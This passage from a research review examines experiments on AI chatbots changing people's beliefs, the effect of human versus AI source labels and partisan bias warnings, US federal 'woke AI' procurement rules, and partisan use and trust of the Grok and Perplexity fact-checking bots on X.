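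Another possibility is that participants had already heard the counterarguments. By 2025 most Americans had heard the case for the vaccines many times, and people who have already taken an argument into account have no reason to change their minds when they hear it again. But Americans had also heard rebuttals of the election fraud claims for years. Familiarity could still matter if participants heard more new arguments from the chatbot about the election than about vaccines. Researchers could check this by asking participants beforehand which arguments they knew.

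More direct evidence suggests that some people reject a chatbot's answers because they distrust health institutions. Much of the evidence on vaccine safety comes from government agencies and drug companies, and people who distrust those sources can reject it whoever passes it on. For them, being told that the chatbot is an expert or a layperson would make little difference. In *Critically examining the potential for Generative AI conversations to reduce vaccine skepticism* (Hornsey, Smith and colleagues, 2025), 743 vaccine sceptics either read a fact sheet or had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT. The conversation reduced confidence in their sceptical beliefs by 6.4% and their intention to refuse a COVID vaccine by 4.3%, while the fact sheet's effects were below 1.9%. ChatGPT had the most effect on people who doubted that vaccines work, and only a limited effect on those who mistrusted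 institutions.

This doesn't settle whether the underlying problem is distrust or motivation. Some people may have come to distrust health agencies because the agencies recommended something they didn't want to do. Distrust of health agencies also can't explain the climate result, unless it is part of a wider distrust of scientists.

The results may also depend on which statements the researchers chose. Crime statistics can largely settle whether immigrants commit more crimes than citizens. But COVID-19 vaccines do have rare serious side effects, and natural factors do influence the climate, so people can accept much of what the chatbot says and still feel their original statement was partly right. Whether a vaccine counts as "safe" also depends on how much risk a person finds acceptable. The researchers also used different beliefs for the two parties, so two exceptions on the Republican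 side don't show that Republicans are more stubborn. The Democratic beliefs may have been easier to refute.

Low statistical power could produce apparent exceptions even if the conversation worked equally well on every belief. The study divided its participants among many beliefs as well as the three labels, leaving far fewer people for each belief. If a study tested ten beliefs, five for each party, with an 80% chance of detecting the effect on each, two would look like exceptions on average. When there are exactly two, the chance that both are Republican beliefs is 2 in 9. To show that an exception is real, a study would have to find that certainty fell significantly less for that belief than for the others, which is a stricter test than finding no significant fall.

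Other experiments suggest that these beliefs can change, though not by much. Ballot and colleagues recruited 554 people in the US and UK who had negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine, and had them discuss a conspiracy theory about the pandemic. Among those who knew they were talking to an AI, belief in the theory fell by 7 points out of 100, while in the control group it rose by about 1. On climate change, Scimex's *Can ChatGPT turn a climate change sceptic around?* describes an Australian study in which conversations shifted sceptics' views, but the effects were small and inconsistent, and they tended to fade.

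Climate scepticism also covers a range of concerns. In *Addressing climate change skepticism and inaction using human-AI dialogues*, 1,947 people described their main reservation. The most common, given by only 15%, was that climate change has natural causes. Others felt overwhelmed by the problem or worried about the economic cost of climate policies. A chatbot could therefore make someone less sceptical overall without changing their view of the causes.

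The most likely explanation for the two exceptions is that conversations on these subjects have small effects, which Goel's study could easily have missed. Distrust of institutions probably helps keep the effect small for vaccines. There is less reason to think that party identity keeps effects small, given the result for the election fraud belief.

### Two experiments that disagree about the human label

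Boissin and colleagues compared the effects of labelling GPT-4o as an AI and as an expert. Their 955 participants had two rounds of conversation with it about a conspiracy theory or another belief that most experts reject, such as a pseudoscientific claim. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by 10 points and belief in the other claims fell by 5. The label made no significant difference, and neither did instructing GPT-4o to write in a more human style.

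To check whether the study had been too small to find a difference, Boissin's team calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two statistical models predict the data. A model without the label and writing style predicted the data about 500,000 times better than one that included them. However, the larger model also contained every combination of label, style and type of belief, and much of the ratio may be a penalty for those extra terms. The ratio may therefore overstate the evidence against a label effect, and an effect of a point or two remains possible.

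Ballot and colleagues got a different result in a similar experiment. They told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a social worker in training. To make the human labels believable, they invented detailed backstories, delayed the replies, added occasional spelling mistakes and ran the study only during office hours. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the replies under all labels, and a second copy of the model rewrote them in a human-like tone. Belief in the COVID-related conspiracy theory fell by about 13 points under the human labels, nearly twice as much as under the AI label.

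Participants rated the AI-labelled partner as less neutral, and as more of a threat to their freedom and self-image. The researchers had predicted the opposite, thinking people would be less defensive with a machine because conceding a point to it wouldn't lower their status and because machines seem impartial. In a statistical analysis, perceived neutrality accounted for about two thirds of the human label's advantage. But participants rated neutrality after the conversation, so those who had changed their minds might have judged their partner to be fairer because they had been persuaded.

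Some of the disagreement between the two experiments may come from people who saw through the deception. In Boissin's study, 45% of those in the expert group later described the speaker as human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. So between 45% and 79% believed they had talked to a person. If talking to a human adds 6 points, as in Ballot's study, the expert label would have added only about 3 to 5 points on average. But Boissin's team still found no difference when they excluded people who suspected an AI.

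Ballot's team excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, roughly a third of those whose partner was labelled human. The people who remained may have been more trusting, and so easier to persuade, whereas the AI group had no such filter. If the excluded people's beliefs had changed as much as the AI group's, including them would reduce the human label's advantage from 5.9 points to about 4. If their beliefs had not changed at all, the advantage would be under 2 points. The exclusions could therefore explain much of the advantage, but would not easily explain all of it.

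Ballot and colleagues suggest two other reasons for the difference. People may be warier of AI on questions about their own health, and they may have become warier of it in general by the later study. Nobody has tested either explanation by varying the topic and the label in the same experiment. The human labels also differed. Boissin's "expert" implied knowledge, while Ballot's students and journalists were closer to the fellow respondent in Goel's study, who had no clear advantage or disadvantage compared with ChatGPT.

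PsyPost describes an experiment in which Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans a short AI-written message about a policy, such as paying college athletes. The message moved support by nearly 10 points, and labeling the author as an AI or a human policy expert made no significant difference.

Across these experiments, the advantage of a human label ranged from zero to about 6 points. Anyone who wants to mislead people with a chatbot therefore has some reason to pass it off as human, as both Goel and Ballot's team warn. But the text also persuades people who know it comes from an AI, so labelling it as AI would give them limited protection.

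### A bot that corrects vaccine myths on Reddit

Most people see corrections while reading other people's arguments. In *Parental Perceptions of Dynamic Exchanges of Human Papillomavirus Vaccine Misinformation and Corrections*, Tang, Burston and colleagues (2025) studied this with 1,576 American parents whose children were not fully vaccinated against HPV. Some parents saw a mock Reddit post claiming that the vaccine increases the risk of multiple sclerosis and other autoimmune diseases. Below it, either an account called "AI_checker" or an ordinary user posted the same correction. A control group saw neither the claim nor a correction.

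| What parents saw | Accuracy of belief about autoimmune disease (1 to 5) | Attitude to the vaccine (11-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.26 | 7.56 |
| Claim corrected by the bot | 3.53 | 7.59 |
| Claim corrected by a user | 3.34 | 7.61 |

Parents who saw the bot's correction had significantly more accurate beliefs than the control group, while those who saw the user's correction did not. But the difference between the bot and user groups was not significant, so we can't conclude that the bot's correction worked better. Attitudes to the vaccine were almost identical in all three groups.

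In other versions, a second user replied that children who aren't having sex don't need the vaccine. Parents' beliefs and attitudes were no different whether the bot answered this new point, the bot repeated its first correction, a user answered, or nobody did. Tang and colleagues had expected the bot to do better when it answered the new point, and the experiments in which tailored arguments changed minds suggest the same. But the bot was answering a stranger's objection, and a parent watching may have had a different one.

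The labels in this study were also easy to miss. Only 46% to 60% of parents correctly identified who made the first correction, and only 37% to 49% identified who made the second. This may be realistic, since people often forget where they read something on social media, but it makes the experiment a weak test of how parents respond when they know a correction comes from AI.

### A nurse, an "AI nurse" and ChatGPT

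The preference for humans is clearer when researchers make sure that people notice the source and then ask about it. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) had 1,502 American adults read conversations in which fictional patients asked about eggs and cholesterol, chest pain, and freezing eggs to preserve fertility. Participants were told that the advice came from a licensed nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT. The researchers removed anyone who couldn't identify the source.

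| Rating | Human nurse | "AI nurse" | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility of the advice (1 to 5) | 3.53 | 3.13 | 3.21 |
| Whether the patient should follow it (1 to 4) | 3.36 | 3.20 | 3.22 |
| Competence of the source (1 to 7) | 5.60 | 4.82 | 4.88 |
| Benevolence of the source (1 to 7) | 5.39 | 4.76 | 4.81 |

The first two rows cover the questions about cholesterol and chest pain. The human nurse scored higher on every measure, and the "AI nurse" did no better overall than ChatGPT despite its medical training. People still rated both AI sources above the midpoint for competence and benevolence. They did not see the AI advice as less politically biased than the nurse's, but few saw much bias in any of the advice.

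The content of the advice mattered about as much as its source. Some participants read advice that was accurate but surprising, for example that a patient trying to lower their cholesterol could eat full-fat dairy products if they cut down on carbohydrates. They rated it 0.34 points less credible than the expected advice, similar to the gap between the nurse and the AI sources. Few people strongly want advice about a stranger's cholesterol to reach a particular conclusion, so participants seem to have simply relied on their prior beliefs. Surprising advice lost more credibility in the chest pain scenario, where a mistake could be fatal.

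Landrum and colleagues also measured medical scepticism, with statements such as "I understand my health better than most doctors do". More sceptical people rated the "AI nurse" as more competent, but they did not rate ChatGPT as more competent. They also rated the human nurse as less benevolent. An AI with medical knowledge may appeal to people who want expertise without the medical establishment.

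Chatbots might therefore reach people who won't listen to doctors, but the pattern is weak. The correlation between scepticism and the competence rating of the "AI nurse" was 0.18, so scepticism accounts for about 3% of the variation in those ratings. The researchers estimate that a person would need to be roughly two and a half standard deviations more sceptical than average to rate the two nurses as equally competent, and very few people are. In Hornsey's study, the vaccine sceptics who mistrusted institutions changed least, so a medical sceptic who thinks well of an AI may still not accept what it tells them about vaccines.

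### Why credibility ratings and belief change can come apart

Landrum's participants rated the human nurse as clearly more credible, but Boissin's participants did not believe an expert more than an AI. The two findings are compatible, partly because the studies asked different things. A question about credibility directs people's attention to the speaker, but when they are arguing about their own belief, they are thinking about the argument.

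The nurse's advantage was smaller when Landrum's participants said whether the patient should follow the advice than when they judged the advice itself. The source explained about 3% of the variation in credibility ratings, but only 1% of the variation in whether people would recommend the advice. The source might affect participants' own behaviour even less, or more if they were frightened and had to decide quickly. The study doesn't show which, because the patients were fictional and participants had no belief of their own at stake.

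People can also dislike a speaker who changes their minds, as in Coppock's Thanksgiving example. The Wisconsin Energy Institute's *Chats with AI shift attitudes on climate change* describes an experiment with GPT-3, an older model, in which climate sceptics were disappointed with the chatbot but left the conversation more supportive of the scientific consensus.

People's ratings of an AI can result from belief change as well as cause it. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a review of the research, describes a study in which people who had changed their minds became more favourable to AI, while those who had resisted became more negative. So when researchers measure trust or neutrality only after the conversation, as Ballot's team did, a link with belief change doesn't show which caused which.

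These experiments randomized the source label, but never presented the speaker as a member of the other party. An expert, a nurse and a chatbot differ in how much they seem to know, but people may forgive ignorance more readily than hostility. In *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (Dolan, 2025), Boissin cautions that source effects may still matter in other settings, and plans to test an AI that participants have reason to distrust or see as an adversary.

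## What happens when people are warned that the chatbot is biased

DiGiuseppe and Robison told some participants, just before they talked to ChatGPT, that it was biased against their party. These participants changed their minds about a quarter less than the others and argued back more. It is hard to tell whether they argued out of party loyalty or ordinary caution, but a newer experiment suggests that caution may be enough.

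### The warnings

The analysis covers 2,144 Americans who took part in December 2025 and early January 2026. Each of them discussed one economic misconception that they held. There were six:

- The government must cut spending in hard times, as a household does.
- Rent control improves the amount and quality of affordable housing.
- Every job an immigrant takes is one fewer for a US citizen.
- Trade deficits are bad because they close factories and cost jobs.
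- Tax cuts pay for themselves.
- Buying American-made products makes the country wealthier.

ChatGPT, running the model GPT-4.1, argued for the economists' view in every conversation. The groups differed only in what they saw beforehand.

A quarter of participants saw a screen with no information. Another quarter read a general warning that no AI system is perfectly neutral but that companies work to reduce bias, along with advice to treat the answers as helpful but not definitive. The third group read a light partisan warning. Republicans in this group read that ChatGPT had learned from a lot of left-leaning material in mainstream media, academic sources and progressive websites, which might tilt its answers against conservatives. Democrats read the reverse, with cable news, X and conservative websites named as the sources.

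The last group read a strong partisan warning, which described the chatbot's bias more firmly and added facts about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Republicans read that Altman had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler and donated $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden, and saw a photo of him with the Democrat Nancy Pelosi. Democrats read that Altman had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund and criticized their party, and saw a photo of him with Trump at the White House. The photos were authentic and the facts about Altman were true.

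### How much persuasion was lost

| Message before the conversation | Average fall in agreement with the misconception (0–4 scale) | Persuasion lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | – |
| General warning | About 1.17 | About 2% |
| Light partisan warning | 0.93 | 23% |
| Strong partisan warning | 0.86 | 28% |

The last column compares each fall with the 1.20 points in the group that saw no message. For the strong warning, the difference is 0.34 points (1.20 − 0.86), or 28% of 1.20. For the light warning, it is 0.27 points, or 23%. The margins of error run from 16% to 40% for the strong warning and from 9% to 35% for the light one.

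These percentages may be somewhat too low. Part of the 1.20-point fall is probably the downward drift of high first answers described earlier. Drift cancels out of the 0.34-point difference, but it inflates the 1.20 points that the difference is divided by. If drift were 0.30 points, for example, the conversation itself would have moved unwarned people by 0.90 points and strongly warned people by 0.56, a loss of 38%.

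Complete changes of mind became rarer too. Without a message, 34.4% of participants either switched to the economists' statement or stopped agreeing with the misconception. After the strong warning, 22.1% did, a drop of more than a third.

Most of the persuasive effect remained, however, and a little distrust would be enough to explain the reduction. Under Bayes' rule, the listener in the earlier vaccine example would be persuaded 28% less if they thought there was about a 12% chance that the chatbot would give the same answer whatever the truth.

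The facts about Altman seem to have added little. The strong warning removed only 0.07 points more than the light one, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The general warning removed about 0.03 points, but the margin of error extends to a loss of 0.20 points, or 17% of the persuasion, so a modest effect remains possible.

People who read the strong warning also rated ChatGPT's arguments as less persuasive (d = −0.31) and were less willing to use AI to challenge their opinions again (d = −0.20). They became less keen on politicians using AI to learn about policy (d = −0.24), but their general trust in AI chatbots fell by only a tenth of a standard deviation.

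### Scoring 2,144 transcripts

To find out how the warnings worked, DiGiuseppe and Robison checked whether people disengaged, dismissed what ChatGPT wrote or counter-argued. They could measure effort by counting words, but they needed another way to measure dismissal and counter-arguing.

The researchers used a method that DiGiuseppe and Michael Flynn describe in *Scaling Open-ended Survey Responses Using LLM-Paired Comparisons*. An LLM, GPT-5 mini, read two transcripts at a time and picked the one in which the human was more argumentative. The researchers paired each transcript with 15 others at random, so each appeared in about 30 of the roughly 32,000 comparisons. They then repeated the process for dismissiveness. Choosing between two transcripts is simpler than rating one on its own, since the judge doesn't have to decide what counts as a 7 out of 10.

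The Bradley–Terry model turns these choices into a score for each transcript. As *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) explains, it gives each text a positive "strength" and assumes that

probability that A beats B = strength of A ÷ (strength of A + strength of B)

If one transcript has a strength of 3 and another has a strength of 1, the judge should pick the first as more argumentative three times out of four. A computer finds the strengths that best fit all the judge's choices. Two transcripts that were never compared directly can still be ranked through the others they were compared with. Thirty comparisons leave each estimate uncertain, so DiGiuseppe and Robison drew ten plausible values for every transcript, ran their analysis on each set of values and combined the results.

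People who read the strong warning wrote more than the unwarned group, and their replies were more argumentative. There was little sign that any warning made people disengage or become more dismissive. DiGiuseppe and Robison conclude that this pattern best fits motivated reasoning. In their view, the warning turned the conversation into a partisan contest, and people defended their side.

### Party loyalty or caution?

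The transcripts rule out one simple form of source discounting, in which people who are told the chatbot is biased stop paying attention and type as little as possible. But people can discount a source and still take an interest in its argument, and they may ask more questions than people who trust it.

The argumentativeness score can't separate people who want to learn the answer from partisans who want to win. The judge was told to count a person as argumentative for disputing a claim or offering a counter-argument, but also for demanding justification, so a participant who asked ChatGPT for its evidence on rent control would score higher in either case. Dismissiveness might have been a better sign of motivated reasoning, since the researchers expected motivated people to dismiss evidence as well as argue against it, but it did not clearly increase.

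People may also have argued because they were not persuaded. Each person replied three times, and someone who found the first answer unconvincing, for whatever reason, had more to object to later. Length could also matter, because strongly warned people wrote longer replies, which contain more material that a judge might read as pushback.

If the warning works by provoking party loyalty, it should affect strong partisans more than weak ones, and people who dislike the other party more than people who don't. DiGiuseppe and Robison found no significant difference in either case. The warning's effect also didn't clearly depend on people's party, how much they trusted AI beforehand, or how much they said they knew about the topic. The estimated effect was somewhat larger among Democrats than Republicans, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

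These null results are only weak evidence against the partisan explanation, because the study was too small to compare subgroups well. The margin of error on the difference between two equal halves of a sample is about twice the margin on the overall effect, or about 0.34 points here. The strong warning could have reduced persuasion by 0.50 points among strong partisans and only 0.18 among weak ones without the difference being statistically significant.

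The warnings reduced persuasion even when a participant's misconception went against their own party's usual position. Some Republicans, for example, favoured rent control, so they had no party position to defend when ChatGPT argued against it. If they took the warning literally, they should even have found the argument more convincing, since a left-leaning chatbot would have little reason to attack rent control. People seem to have taken "biased against you" as a reason to be on guard in general, without working out which way the bias should push a particular answer. This is neither careful use of Bayes' rule nor defence of a party position, although some people may have been unwilling to concede anything to a tool they now associated with the other side.

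### A warning that doesn't mention parties

The general warning differed from the partisan ones in party content, but it was also much milder. It told people that companies were working on the problem and gave them no particular reason to expect a slanted answer. Its tiny effect therefore doesn't show that bias matters to people only when it favours their opponents.

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a more alarming warning that didn't mention parties. They told people that LLMs can have motives other than accuracy, that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present only one side. In the first of two experiments, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5, from Elon Musk's company xAI.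 The models argued against the participant's view, or for a randomly chosen side if the participant was near the middle.

Orchinik and Rand estimate that the warnings reduced belief change by 48%, with a margin of error from 37% to 60%. In the second experiment, some people were also told which side the model was instructed to argue for, but this made no detectable difference.

The true reduction may be smaller than 48%. Orchinik and Rand calculated a percentage for each topic or style of argument and then averaged the percentages. The warnings reduced belief change by an average of 2.1 points out of 100, while unwarned participants moved by about 8.4 points, which suggests a reduction of a quarter. The two averages weight the topics differently, so neither is clearly the right one. Even a quarter is close to the reduction from DiGiuseppe and Robison's partisan warnings, even though Orchinik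 and Rand's warnings gave nobody a reason to defend their party.

A blunt warning about manipulation can therefore make people resist without appealing to party loyalty. But people often resent being manipulated, and may resist for that reason alone, without weighing the evidence calmly. Some may also have guessed that the researchers wanted them to resist, although the first experiment included choosing which of two charities would receive $100, so an answer meant to please the researchers could have sent the money to the charity they liked less.

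Orchinik and Rand's warning was accurate, since the models had instructions to argue one side. ChatGPT also had such instructions in DiGiuseppe and Robison's study, so people there were right to be suspicious, though not for the reason the warnings gave. But ChatGPT was arguing for a view that most academic economists hold, so those warnings left more people with a misconception. Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in general trust in AI, but they did not test whether people who had read their warning still accepted accurate corrections.

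Warnings may work differently for factual beliefs. In *Just the Facts*, telling conspiracy believers the chatbot's aim in advance made no detectable difference, but the result was too imprecise to settle the question.

### The same evidence in a hostile setting

Kim's experiments on the Affordable Care Act, reported in *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts*, provide stronger evidence that partisan feeling itself makes people resist, though they didn't involve chatbots. In the first experiment, participants read strong or weak evidence that the law was either slowing or speeding up the growth of healthcare costs. Democrats and Republicans both shifted their views towards the evidence they read, even when it was bad for their side, and weak evidence did not make them more biased.

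The second experiment, with 4,506 participants in 2018, added hostility. Before reading about the law, some people wrote about why they were dissatisfied with their own party. Others wrote about why they preferred it and disliked the other one, which widened the gap between their feelings towards the two parties by 6 or 7 points out of 100. Participants then read the evidence in either a civil version or one with insults, such as calling Republicans in Washington "idiotic". Kim treated the setting as calm only if people had criticized their own party and read the civil version.

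| Evidence | Change in attitude in the calm setting (points out of 100) | Change in hostile settings (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Bad for the reader's side | 6 | 3 |
| Good for the reader's side | 4 | 7 |

Hostility halved the effect of unwelcome evidence. Insults may have caused part of this reduction by making the writer seem less fair, which would be ordinary source discounting. The writing task is a better test of hostility itself because it gave people no information about who had produced the evidence. After reading the same civil evidence for the law, Republicans who had criticized their own party became 6 points more favourable to it, while those who had just written about disliking the Democrats didn't change their views.

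Welcome evidence also became more persuasive in hostile settings, which motivated reasoning predicts but distrust can't easily explain. However, listing the other party's faults might have reminded people of real reasons to doubt its health law. Criticizing one's own party isn't a neutral starting point either, though people in the first experiment were about as open to unwelcome evidence without doing this task.

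So partisan hostility can cause resistance, but it is less clear that it did so in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment. Their strong warning was more provocative, with a Hitler comparison and a photo of Altman beside a political opponent, but it worked barely better than a dry paragraph about training data. If anger were the main cause, we would expect a larger gap. The simplest reading is that most of the effect came from telling people the source was slanted, though partisan feeling may have added to it. ChatGPT also stayed civil, which may have prevented the kind of fight that the insults in Kim's study created.

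Researchers could test this by combining the two designs. They could warn some people of a partisan bias and others, just as bluntly, of a commercial one, and have the chatbot argue sometimes for the person's party and sometimes against it. If the partisan warning made people accept arguments for their own party more readily, as hostility did in Kim's study, caution would be a poor explanation.

### Attacks on chatbots outside the laboratory

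DiGiuseppe and Robison's warnings resemble claims Americans already hear. Musk has blamed a left-wing lean in AI on "woke" (socially progressive) training data. Critics on the left have mostly raised other concerns. In 2019 the Democratic congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez warned that automated systems reproduce human bias, and in early 2026 left-wing organizers backed a "QuitGPT" campaign as AI companies and their executives gave more money to political campaigns. Republicans were warier of ChatGPT than Democrats to begin with. The partisan warnings raised suspicion in both parties, and Democrats largely caught up.

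Trump has made the accusation of bias part of government policy. His July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, argues that ideological bias can distort the quality and accuracy of AI output, and singles out diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as an especially destructive example. The order covers only the LLMs that federal agencies buy, which must be truthful and politically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into these models' answers unless users ask for them or can easily see them.

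In December 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies how to apply the order. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires agencies to ask a vendor for its acceptable use policy, a document describing the model, guidance for users and a way to report biased answers. An agency may also request extra items, including the results of bias tests, if it thinks it needs them. The Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* described this as a directive to measure and disclose political bias, which is stronger than the actual requirement.

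Critics writing for Lawfare, a website on law and national security, object that vendors can evaluate themselves and that existing contracts get "a free pass". However, OMB told agencies to add the new terms to existing contracts where practicable, and no later than when they extend them.

Companies had different complaints. A trade group representing Microsoft, OpenAI and others called a draft of the contract rules vague and hard to carry out, arguing that LLMs give probabilistic answers and cannot be perfectly accurate (Sun Media, 2026, *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性*, a Chinese-language news summary). Palantir and Nvidia also objected to the draft, Will (2026) reported in August in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much federal purchasing, issued AI contract terms around the start of October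 that incorporated some of the public comments (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The terms took effect on October 19 (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). The Pentagon followed the next day with standard contract language for applying the neutrality principles. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, describes this language as mandatory but open to tailoring.

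People can also hear that a chatbot is politically biased during a dispute about something else. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke" company after it refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, Sun Media reports. The dispute was about military use, but someone who hears the remark may also trust Claude's answers on taxes or abortion less. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, two opposite accusations against the same chatbot both made it less persuasive, which suggests that an accusation doesn't have to be accurate to have this effect.

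The effect of such attacks in ordinary life is hard to estimate. DiGiuseppe and Robison studied a single conversation with one model, seconds after people had read the warning, and did not contact them again. Someone who heard months ago that ChatGPT is woke, and has since found it useful for recipes and tax forms, may have stopped caring. But people hear real accusations many times, which could strengthen the effect. The topics were economic, and many participants probably had little personal stake in them. A warning about political bias might matter more for COVID-19 vaccines, because they divide the parties. It might matter less if people who refuse the vaccines already distrust the health agencies that a chatbot cites.

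Real accusations also come from particular people, whereas the researchers presented their warnings as plain information. Each participant read only about a bias towards the other party, but when Trump calls a chatbot woke, Democrats hear it too. They may discount the accusation or even take it as a recommendation. Such attacks could therefore lower a chatbot's influence among Republicans but leave it unchanged or raise it among Democrats.

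## How partisans judge Grok, Perplexity and other chatbots

DiGiuseppe and Robison had to tell people that ChatGPT was biased, but with some chatbots, the name alone may lead people to suspect bias. Elon Musk owns both the social network X and its built-in chatbot, Grok, so many people who read Grok's answers already have an opinion of its owner. Perplexity, an AI search company with no comparable political reputation, also has a bot on X. Anyone who doubts a post can tag either bot in a reply, and the bot's answer appears publicly below.

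*@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) covers every English-language request to check a post that Grok and Perplexity received from users between February and September 2025. These 1,671,841 requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots, and most concerned politics, economics or current events. According to Indicator, a publication about online deception, "@grok is this true" was the most common message to Grok in its first six months on X.

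### Who asks, and about whose posts

Rand writes that Republicans were 59% more likely than Democrats to ask Grok for a fact-check, while Democrats were 16% more likely than Republicans to ask Perplexity. This pattern suggests that people don't see the two bots as interchangeable, but it doesn't prove that each side trusts its preferred bot more. Some people tag Grok to embarrass an opponent, and Musk's admirers may use his products more.

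Both parties were more likely to request checks on posts by Republicans, which were about twice as likely to be checked as posts by Democrats. Both bots also rated Republicans' posts inaccurate more often than Democrats'. These figures cover only posts that users chose to check, so they don't show what share of all Republican or Democratic posts is false.

In earlier research that Renault and colleagues cite, professional fact-checkers and groups of ordinary users found the same imbalance that appears in Grok's ratings. Their findings are more informative than Grok's ratings, which seem to go against the side of Grok's owner but aren't especially strong evidence if Grok itself leans left, as the blind ratings described below suggest.

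### How often the bots agree

When both bots rated the same post, they gave the same rating only about half the time. In 13.6% of cases, one rated the claim true and the other rated it false. A user who dislikes one bot's rating therefore has a fair chance of getting one they prefer from the other.

Renault and colleagues also compared the bots with professional fact-checkers on a sample of 100 posts.

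| Who rated the posts | How often the ratings agreed |
|---|---|
| Grok's and Perplexity's bots (all posts that both rated) | 52.6% |
| Grok's bot and fact-checkers (100 posts) | 54.5% |
| Perplexity's bot and fact-checkers (100 posts) | 57.7% |
| Fact-checkers with one another (100 posts) | 64.0% |

The last row is the fairest standard for judging the bots, because professionals disagreed with one another more than a third of the time. Grok's 54.5% therefore doesn't mean that it was wrong about nearly half the posts. The Grok bot fell 9.5 points short of the human level, and the Perplexity bot fell 6.3 points short. Grok 4 did as well as the professionals when the researchers used it through the interface that Musk's company xAI offers to software developers. The Grok bot may therefore have done worse because of how X had set it up, or because it ran on an older model for part of the period.

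Some errors were more serious than a borderline rating. Glauser (2026) reports in *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* that the bots in the preprint by Renault's team rated as true between 21% and 28% of the posts that X's Community Notes had deemed misleading. Breaking news is particularly difficult for chatbots. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) analyzed about 130,000 posts from the war's first days and found that Grok gave inaccurate and conflicting answers.

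Community Notes are corrections that users write, and X displays one only if people who usually disagree rate it as helpful. Proposals for new notes fell substantially after Grok's launch. Renault and colleagues don't claim that Grok caused the fall, but in a separate analysis described by Indicator, Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou found that requests, notes and ratings all dropped below the trend they would have expected without Grok. If Grok is replacing the notes, X is moving from a system that requires some agreement between political opponents to one that many people associate with Musk.

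### The same fact-check, with and without the name

Whether people use a bot is weak evidence of how much they believe it, so Renault and colleagues also ran a preregistered survey experiment with 1,592 Americans. Reading the bots' fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. The researchers told only some participants which model had written the fact-check. Among them, responses to Grok's fact-checks split by party, but responses to Perplexity's did not. Rand adds that trust in Grok was also highly polarized.

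The labels in the experiments by Goel, Boissin and Ballot mostly indicated how much the speaker was likely to know, and they made at most a modest difference. People may also infer from the name "Grok" which political side the chatbot favors.

Either source discounting or motivated reasoning could explain this result. A Democrat who thinks Musk has tuned Grok to favour the right has a reason to doubt it when its verdicts favour Republicans, but would also like to reject those verdicts for partisan reasons. Republicans who expect the same lean are a better test. When Grok rates a Republican senator's claim as false, they should find the verdict especially convincing if they are only judging the source, and resist it if they are defending their party. Researchers would need a sample much larger than 1,592 to compare reactions to each combination of party, verdict and bot.

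### What people see when the name is hidden

Readers who don't know the source of Grok's answers don't find them conservative, which suggests that partisans judge Grok by its reputation and not by what it writes. The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall gave 24 LLMs from eight companies 30 political questions, on subjects such as school vouchers, birthright citizenship and transgender rights. They then showed pairs of answers to 10,007 Americans without naming the models, and asked about the slant of each. According to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), both Democrats and Republicans judged nearly all the models to lean towards Democratic views, across 180,126 evaluations.

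Perceived slant is the political lean that readers see in an answer, whether or not it is there. Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that people saw a left lean in nearly all the models' answers to 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a left lean in models from all eight companies, and Democrats did in models from seven. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived lean, four times that of Google's. Averaged over all participants, the perceived slant of Google's and DeepSeek's models was statistically indistinguishable from neutral. Both Democrats and Republicans rated xAI's models as the second most left-leaning, after OpenAI's.

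*AI's Political Architecture* (Hall, 2025) describes a repeat of the study with models released by late summer 2025, in which Grok this time came out as the most left-leaning of all. Republicans saw more left slant than Democrats did in every major model, but Democrats also saw a left slant in three of the five. Democrats who mistook their own views for the neutral position should not have noticed a lean towards their own side, so that mistake alone does not seem to explain perceived slant.

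While Republicans on X were favouring Grok, Americans who saw its answers without its name thought the answers leaned left. The comparison isn't exact, because Westwood's team asked about contested policies while X users mostly wanted to know whether a post was true, and the bot on X may answer differently from the model the researchers tested. Even so, it suggests that people judge Grok largely by its owner and its reputation. If trust in a chatbot depends on who owns it rather than on what it writes, its users may be slow to notice when the answers get worse, and so may be easier to deceive.

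Newer models seem to show a similar lean. The Decoder reports that in a later Washington Post test of six chatbots, Grok and Arya, a chatbot from the right-wing network Gab, leaned left more often than not. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 leaned furthest left, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93% of cases. The Post required very short answers, which leave little room for a second side, so its results probably exaggerate the lean people see in ordinary use. Aldahoul and colleagues likewise found much less lean in replies to real users' questions.

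### Asking a chatbot to be neutral

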